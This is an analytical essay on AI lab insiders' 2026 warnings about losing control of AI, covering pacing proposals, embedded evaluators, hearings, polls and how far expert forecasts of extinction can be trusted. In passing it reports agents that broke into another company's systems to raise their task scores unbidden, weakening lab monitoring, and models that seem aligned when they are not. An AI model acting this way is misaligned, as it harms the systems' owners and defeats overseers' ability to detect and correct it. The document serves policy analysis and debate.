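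Anthropic's own 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year, so its rule limits the pace much less. Neither version stops research during the wait, because the previous model can continue it. A lab could also describe capabilities work as safety work, and Anthropic currently decides for itself which is which.

### Amodei's essay

Amodei published the first "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, six days after Pachocki's essay and four days after Coxon resigned. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reported that he thought groups of AI agents acting against orders might seize control of the internet, perhaps within six months. He proposed a three-point plan that included cooperation between rival labs. He told CBS that he had not fully appreciated what progress this fast would be like.

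Coxon probably did not give Amodei the idea, despite the timing. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had already complained that politics was moving too slowly for AI, and Anthropic called that month for the option to slow down. Altman endorsed the September essay on the day it appeared, writing that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). The resignation may still have affected the essay's timing or tone, since Anthropic was under heavy scrutiny that week.

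### What the labs have let evaluators see

Amodei promised that independent evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research had already each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and OpenAI could redact the public summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

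Anthropic has come closest to keeping the promise. In October it gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those its own risk teams use. METR can publish its conclusions without permission. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the arrangement but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

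Anthropic's other choice, the consulting firm Accenture, looks less independent. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued publicly that embedded evaluators should not have significant commercial ties to the labs they assess.

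OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. The assessors get the resources that OpenAI thinks each evaluation needs. Apollo can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. He thinks Anthropic has fallen short too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he attributes this partly to the labs' wish to protect their intellectual property.

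### Christiano's seat on the board

A citation doesn't prove influence. When Paul Christiano announced on 9 September that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit board, he wrote that he "resonated with" Pachocki's essay. But the essay was three days old, and companies rarely recruit a director that quickly. He also had his own estimate of the risk.

His arrival may matter more for the changes it later causes. He serves on the committee that oversees safety and security, and he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge the company by behavior they can verify.

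### From a researcher's statement to the Senate

Daniel Kokotajlo's Senate testimony is the clearest example of a capabilities researcher's warning reaching lawmakers. On 30 September he quoted Dan Selsam's statement twice before a subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican. In one passage Selsam admitted that he barely looked at raw code anymore and struggled to engage deeply with his model's explanations. In the other he predicted that "models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not".

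Kokotajlo used these passages to argue that labs are losing the ability to notice when their models have the wrong goals. Because Selsam was describing his own working day, his account was more useful to the senators than another opinion about extinction. But Kokotajlo spent much of his time on the Hugging Face break-in. He complained that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents and had spent only six days on site. He would probably have made the same case without Selsam, though with less support from inside a lab.

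Five days later Coxon testified to the New York City Council, which had called its first hearing of all 51 members since 2022. He said humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI on the current path. He also said that his last work at Anthropic was an effort to "automate" himself, that AI wrote most of the labs' code, and that people no longer checked it very carefully (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*).

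Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not put a number on the worst-case risk. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not appear despite a subpoena, and Speaker Julie Menin said she would go to court over it (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*).

Menin had called the hearing to weigh ten bills. One would ban the sale or use of certain models in the city unless a third party had validated them and a person could shut them down, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Another would protect workers who report a serious AI danger. The bills were still pending after the hearing, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. On 12 November the council passed a law on algorithms by 44 votes to 5, but it doesn't address loss of control of AI. It bans companies from using people's personal data to charge them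 different prices, as Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* reported.

### What Congress has proposed

The break-ins had clearly alarmed some members of Congress before the September warnings. On 10 August, House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked for public hearings at which AI chief executives would testify under oath about the summer's security incidents. As members of the minority party, they could not call a hearing themselves. They also sent OpenAI 23 written questions, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026).

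The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently. Bernie Sanders relied on expert warnings when he argued for action in December, saying that "many of the most knowledgeable people in the world" think AI can't be controlled. He had hosted Hinton's briefing at the Capitol in September, so Hinton is a more likely influence than the lab researchers. The AI Kill Switch Act reflects a more modest idea, that companies should remain able to stop their systems after a breach. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear agreement yet on which ideas could become law.

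The FRONTIER Act comes closer to addressing the researchers' central worry. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it so that labs would have to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Pachocki, Coxon, Amodei and the signatories of the July letter had all warned about automated research, so nobody can credit the changes to any one of them. Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

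The midterm elections made such bills more likely to pass. From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They have promised to investigate the AI companies' safety incidents and Nvidia's chip sales to China. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has not ruled out a special AI committee, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

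They would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. If every member voted and the Democrats stayed united, an override would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### The White House accord and Trump's refusal to slow down

In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump, agreeing to internal and external safety audits. Amodei had proposed outside evaluators about two weeks earlier, and OpenAI now presents its November agreements as a way of keeping the accord. But the accord is voluntary, whereas Pachocki had asked for enforced standards, and Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing".

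The same month, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, Axios reported. The July signatories had wanted international work on pacing. An incident channel could help build the trust that work requires, but it doesn't limit anyone's training. Both governments also had their own reasons to set one up after a summer of break-ins.

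Trump's two main stated reasons for refusing to slow AI development are that the United States must keep its lead over China and that AI helps drive the American stock market. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that he has also called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

His strongest argument concerns China. Amodei replies that American models are generally six to 12 months ahead, so the country has time for some delay, and that tighter controls on chip exports would slow China down. That reply works well for a single six-week delay, but a rule that applied to every new model would hold American labs back more. With two generations a year and a 75-day wait for each, the labs could lose up to five months of the new models' help with research every year. Their progress would slow by less than that, because they could keep using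 older models. Still, the case for such a rule depends heavily on the chip controls or on China accepting similar limits.

### What the polls can show

Most Americans wanted slower AI development years before Coxon resigned. Pollsters found this in August 2023, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, and again in 2025, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The table adds two polls from Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), one from TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development*, and one from Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), the only one that followed the September warnings.

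| Date | Who answered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 1,001 voters | 72% wanted to slow AI development, 8% to speed it up | Vox |
| May 2025 | The public | 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower | The Daily Beast |
| December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | About 80% preferred careful development, 20% rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | Fox News |
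| January 2026 | 1,005 registered voters | About 60% said the use of AI was moving too quickly | Fox News |
| May 2026 | Americans | 71% said AI development was too fast | TechRadar |
| 24–28 September 2026 | US adults | 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" | Los Angeles Times |

The polls show no sign of a jump in September. The last two questions were very similar and the later figure is lower, but different pollsters asked them, so this doesn't show that concern fell. Even a pollster who repeats the same question to about 1,000 people can't reliably detect a change smaller than about four points. Wording also affects the answers. In December, when Fox asked about developing AI, voters under 30 were more likely than older ones to favour a slower pace. In January, when it asked about using AI, those over 65 were more likely to say AI was moving too quickly.

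Few people want AI development to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on its mid-September YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, most of whom thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. They wanted to slow development but not stop it, a position much closer to the July letter than to a permanent ban on superintelligence.

The warnings may have made AI more important to people who were already uneasy about it. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The question combined AI with data centres, so some of these voters were probably thinking about their electricity bills. Voters also did not clearly trust the winning party on AI. In the September poll, 23% expected Democrats to handle it better, 21% expected Republicans to, and 39% trusted neither party.

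### Does pacing protect the leading labs?

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They argue that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also trace it back to the July letter and use that letter as evidence, though its signatories had wanted the government to make coordination possible.

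The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation. The July signatories' problem remains, because no lab wants to slow down alone. Amodei had seen the legal risk and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before it began. The weak point in the plaintiffs' case is that several executives can praise the same essay without promising one another anything.

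Other critics accuse the labs of wanting rules that would lock in their lead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that leading labs can afford large legal teams and would end up writing rules that keep newcomers out. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily made a similar complaint about the first essay, comparing the proposed agreement to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Le Pogam also complains that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI.

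Most small companies don't train frontier models, so rules for those models would not burden them, but the rules could still hurt a well-funded newcomer that was about to catch up. If every leading lab slowed by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same, which benefits whoever is ahead. But Amodei opposes letting a federal law broadly override stricter state laws, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. A company that mainly wanted protection from competitors would have little reason to ask for either.

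### Has the trend bent?

Kokotajlo gave the senators a way to tell whether the labs were really pacing themselves without guessing at anyone's motives. If they were, he said, the trend of progress towards automated AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI would bend downwards, and otherwise they were only talking. At the end of September he thought they had not "meaningfully paced the frontier yet".

AI progress has not visibly slowed so far. OpenAI's agents completed a much larger share of research tasks on their own in October than in March. OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models in November. Mowshowitz wrote that month that AI capabilities were "advancing scary fast".

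Progress at OpenAI could have slowed slightly between March and October without this showing in its figures, which give only one value for each of those months. It is also too early to judge Anthropic's delay, because the model it was due to start training in November would not have been finished yet.

The test could mislead, because the trend could bend if research had simply become harder, or stay straight if pacing had cancelled out an acceleration. The labs also choose which figures to publish, although METR may be able to check some of Anthropic's from the inside. For now, the lack of a visible slowdown will make it hard for the subscribers in the antitrust case to show that they lost anything, and for the companies to show that they have slowed progress at the frontier.

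## How much weight an insider's warning deserves

Kokotajlo could offer the senators a test because labs can measure how much research their agents do, whereas nobody can measure the chance that AI will kill everyone. Many warnings mix the two subjects, with a researcher describing what her agents did last week and then predicting what AI will do to humanity. Her job makes her an excellent witness to what the agents did but helps her much less with the prediction.

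### What capabilities researchers know best

Capabilities researchers know their own work best. When Dan Selsam wrote that he barely looked at raw code anymore, few people could correct him. But their job helps them less in judging claims further from that daily work.

| What a researcher might say | How well placed she is to know | Who might know more |
|---|---|---|
| "Agents write most of our code" | Very well | Nobody outside the lab |
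| "Next year's models will be much stronger" | Fairly well, if the trend holds | People who track many labs at once |
| "We can't reliably oversee these models" | Partly, since other teams do most of this work | Safety researchers and embedded evaluators |
| "Governments won't act in time" | Poorly | Officials, historians and political scientists |
| "AI will probably kill everyone" | No better than other well-informed people, as far as anyone has shown | Nobody yet |

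Even a solid technical finding gives her little support for the last claim. Researchers have found, for example, that training a model on certain narrow tasks can make it misbehave more broadly. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that this is little evidence of how well future alignment methods will work or how rival states will respond. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could put hospital data into their models and compare the results with actual deaths. A forecast of extinction depends on companies, armies and governments as well as on AI, and nobody can check it that way.

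Insiders may misjudge politics in particular. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think people in AI greatly overestimate how much the public cares about it. In their post *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they cite Gallup polls in which about half a percent of Americans name AI or computer technology as the most important issue, although many more express concern when pollsters ask directly about AI.

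A researcher who knows little about institutions may be too hopeful, rather than too gloomy, if they expect a clear warning to produce a sensible response. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that in 2019, just before Covid, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The panel estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year. Since 2009, at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations about pandemics, and governments never carried out most of them.

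Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes coverage of Coxon and Hubinger for relying on the assumption that people who make a technology must know best. This criticism is fair when applied to how reporters treated the odds of extinction. It is less fair when applied to insiders' other claims, because a critic who has never used an unreleased model is at a disadvantage in describing one.

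### Do forecasters of extinction know anything special?

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the most careful case against trusting estimates of the probability of AI existential risk. They published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. When they reposted it in September 2026, they changed "too unreliable" in the title to "(still) too unreliable" and added that the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

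Narayanan and Kapoor ask what evidence someone forecasting extinction by AI could offer a skeptic. An insurer can point to past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to serve the same purpose. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that these forecasters have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" to make their hunches better than anyone else's.

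A good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate the probability of a rare event. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports a figure below 1%. He would put a one-in-a-million danger at one in a hundred, which is ten thousand times too high. But to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, a judge would have to compare them on about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

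Estimates vary as widely as this argument suggests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. A quarter of the AI experts still put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. The median estimate among "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on other questions, was 0.38%.

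One person's figures can also be hard to compare. In September, Paul Christiano gave a 4% chance of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within a year. In November, he put the chance that AI would stop his listeners from living normally within a year at "maybe 20 percent", according to Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*. The November figure included collateral damage as well as death and enslavement, so he may not have changed his mind. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Hinton called a 10% risk "not unreasonable" on the BBC, but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

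Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these figures are guesses, but their argument doesn't show that the danger is small, because the same objection applies to an estimate of 0.1% as to one of 10%. Their case against restrictions also relies on the political principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who gives more weight to avoiding irreversible mistakes could accept their view of forecasting and still want precautions. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence, but thinks expert judgment may be the best available and suggests ways to express uncertainty without a single probability.

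Their objection also doesn't apply to reports about existing models. Pachocki's statement that OpenAI's monitoring is becoming less reliable is an observation that outside evaluators can check. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think Amodei's warning about agents taking over the internet deserves study, though they find his wording somewhat exaggerated.

### LeCun and Khlaaf on the break-ins

Of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, only LeCun isn't deeply worried. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he has "zero concerns" about the summer's incidents. He called them "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed test environments. In his view, the agents did exactly what people had asked.

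In Seoul on 12 October, Yann LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed slowing AI development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He argued that today's AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and that, apart from mathematics and programming, it mostly reproduces what people already know. He also expects AI to improve gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system can suddenly appear. TVW reports that he is more afraid of "capture and centralized control", because AI will come to filter all the information people receive.

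LeCun's exception for mathematics and programming weakens his argument. AI research relies heavily on both, so a system could be mediocre at everything else and still speed up the design of its successor. Gradual improvement can also be fast, as the shrinking intervals between doublings showed. His fear of centralized control may be well founded, but it is compatible with a fear of takeover, since a powerful system could first serve a few people and later escape their control. The two fears do conflict over remedies, because a slowdown might leave a few governments or companies in charge. LeCun also runs an AI company, AMI Labs, so he isn't a disinterested judge either.

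Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute also blames the test setup, but she is more concerned about the language. According to Common Dreams, she wrote that terms such as "rogue" and "loss of human control" lead to "groupthink", and that very few people understand the limits of closed test environments. According to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, in November she distinguished real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction and pointed to established risk assessment methods. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* similarly advises journalists not to exaggerate how human the machines are.

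Peter Wildeford accepts that the agents were pursuing their assigned task, and this worries him because it means an AI system can cause harm without anyone misusing it. He said the model "wanted" to do well. Khlaaf might reject that word, but Wildeford's argument does not depend on it.

They disagree mainly about how to describe what happened. Both could accept that agents broke into another company's systems to raise their score, and that nobody had told them to. Saying the agents "went rogue" adds a theory about motive, while LeCun's claim that they did exactly what they were asked leaves out that nobody asked for an attack. An insider's warning is most useful when it describes the behavior and lets listeners decide what to call it.

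### The charge that warnings are advertising

A warning that a product might destroy the world could attract customers and investors, because it implies that the product is very powerful. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz suggests that for some people such warnings might be "a marketing strategy, at least in part".

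Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* replies that warnings bring hearings and calls for pauses just when the labs need rapid growth to justify their valuations. LeCun, who has no sympathy for the alarm, called it "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both may exaggerate the damage, since Anthropic's stock-market listing still went ahead in November. The company's prospectus mentioned existential dangers, according to Mint's *AI race*, but this is poor evidence of either sincerity or salesmanship, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

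An employee's interests can differ from her lab's. Big Technology notes that people who speak out against AI companies can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. It adds that this doesn't invalidate what they say.

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that most commentators treat the warnings as either true or insincere, when they could be sincere and wrong. The argument about marketing distracts from this possibility. Proving that Coxon meant every word would rebut the charge of marketing, but it would not show whether AI is likely to kill anyone.

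### How selection changes the evidence

Some warnings would probably appear even if the danger were low, because labs attract people who are already worried. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even enthusiasts who join because they believe AI can change the world may easily conclude that the change could be terrible.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the danger is high. If it is high, warnings like those of 2026 appear with probability 0.9. Let s be the probability that they would appear even if the danger were low. After hearing them, she should put the chance that the danger is high at

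(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × s)

| Chance of such warnings if the danger is low (s) | Her estimate after hearing them |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 50% | About 9% |
| 10% | About 32% |
| 1% | About 83% |

The warnings are the same in every row. If they would appear just as often without a serious danger, she learns nothing from them, but if they would hardly ever appear without one, she should be very worried.

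For the simplest kind of warning, s is higher because the labs are large. Suppose one employee in a thousand would publicly predict extinction whatever the evidence. A company with about 5,600 staff, roughly Anthropic's size in July, would then have a more than 99% chance of employing at least one such person. So we learn almost nothing just from hearing that somebody at a lab has resigned in fear. We can learn more from the details of the warning, and from the number and position of the people who give it.

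Several warnings count for much more than one only if they are independent. With s at 10%, a second independent warning would raise the reader's estimate from 32% to 81%. If the second person gave the warning only because they believed the first, the estimate would stay at 32%. Researchers at the same lab see the same results and talk to one another every day, so their warnings are only partly independent.

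### Warnings that are harder to explain away

Self-interest is a less likely explanation for a warning when the insider stands to lose by giving it. Kokotajlo risked his shares and Coxon gave up shares, which is good evidence that both were sincere, but people also make sacrifices for false beliefs. The lack of a sacrifice is only weak evidence of insincerity. Wilkins thinks Christiano undermines his warning by staying on OpenAI's board, but staying is consistent with the warning if Christiano believes he can reduce the risk as a director.

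Specific observations deserve more weight because other people can test them. A pessimistic researcher could predict extinction without having learned anything at work, but she could not easily invent a decline in monitoring that her colleagues and outside evaluators would confirm. An observation is even more convincing if it embarrasses the researcher's employer. By this standard, Pachocki's account of monitoring is better evidence than Coxon's prediction about the end of the decade, although Coxon gave up more to speak.

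Hubinger and Marks were well placed to confirm that people at the labs are afraid, but less able to confirm that the fear is justified, because the same selection and conversations had shaped their own views. Agreement from a rival lab, or from an evaluator who arrived sceptical and saw the evidence, would count for more than agreement from colleagues, as would a change of mind like Hinton's or Selsam's.

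Listeners also need the original wording. The Irish Times reported that an Anthropic whistleblower had put the risk of extinction at more than 10% by 2030, which combines Coxon's date with a figure Hubinger had given for a ten-year period. Wilkins presented Christiano's "coin flip" as the odds over the next year or so, but in the words Wilkins quotes, Christiano set no deadline and was describing what would happen if developers went as fast as they could.

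### How earlier predictions turned out

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. He told The New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He understood image recognition as well as anyone, but radiologists also advise other doctors and take responsibility for diagnoses, and his expertise did not help him predict how quickly hospitals would change those roles.

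Kokotajlo and his co-authors did better with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes a rapid path to superintelligence. In early 2026, they graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had been very roughly 65% as fast as predicted, and that most of their descriptions of events were on track. This was their own assessment, and the scenario's most dramatic predictions were for later years.

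Sceptics have also made bad predictions. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses Pinker, a psychologist, of having doubted with each generation of GPT models since 2019 that the next would be more intelligent. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A confident claim that AI is about to stall therefore deserves at least as much suspicion as a confident prediction of when superintelligence will arrive.

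Someone who predicts AI capabilities correctly can still be wrong about the risk of catastrophe. Harford tells of planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their figure might have been accurate, but they had not thought seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. A researcher could likewise predict every benchmark score for the next five years and be wrong about what people, companies and the models would do. A similar doubt applies to superforecasters, because Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, found limited evidence that their accuracy extends to AI or to the distant future.

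Forecasters can build a relevant record by predicting smaller disasters. Harford describes a project, involving the forecasting expert Philip Tetlock, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People would still be alive to check whether those forecasts were right. For now, the forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Nobody yet knows whether to trust them, and skill at predicting small disasters might not extend to the largest ones.

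### Researchers who don't share the alarm

LeCun is unusual in arguing against the alarm so publicly. A researcher who thinks AI will probably turn out well has no reason to resign over it, and staying in her job isn't news. The public record therefore makes alarm look more common than it is. Frightened researchers also have reasons to keep quiet, so silence isn't evidence of agreement with either side.

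Quite a few researchers are relatively unworried. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less. Even some signatories of the July letter expected a good outcome, and most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that progress would become explosive. Some of these people still see a danger in AI but think it is further away, or that people will have time to deal with it.

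Narayanan defends a similar view from outside the labs. He and Kapoor expect AI to be "only" as important as the industrial revolution. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, presented at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) explained why he wasn't worried about recursive self-improvement. He described his approach as correct and useful unless there is a "discontinuity", meaning a sudden break with the past. The most alarmed researchers expect automated AI research to cause one. Their experience inside the labs should help them notice such a break early, but so far they have shown only that agents are doing much more of the work.
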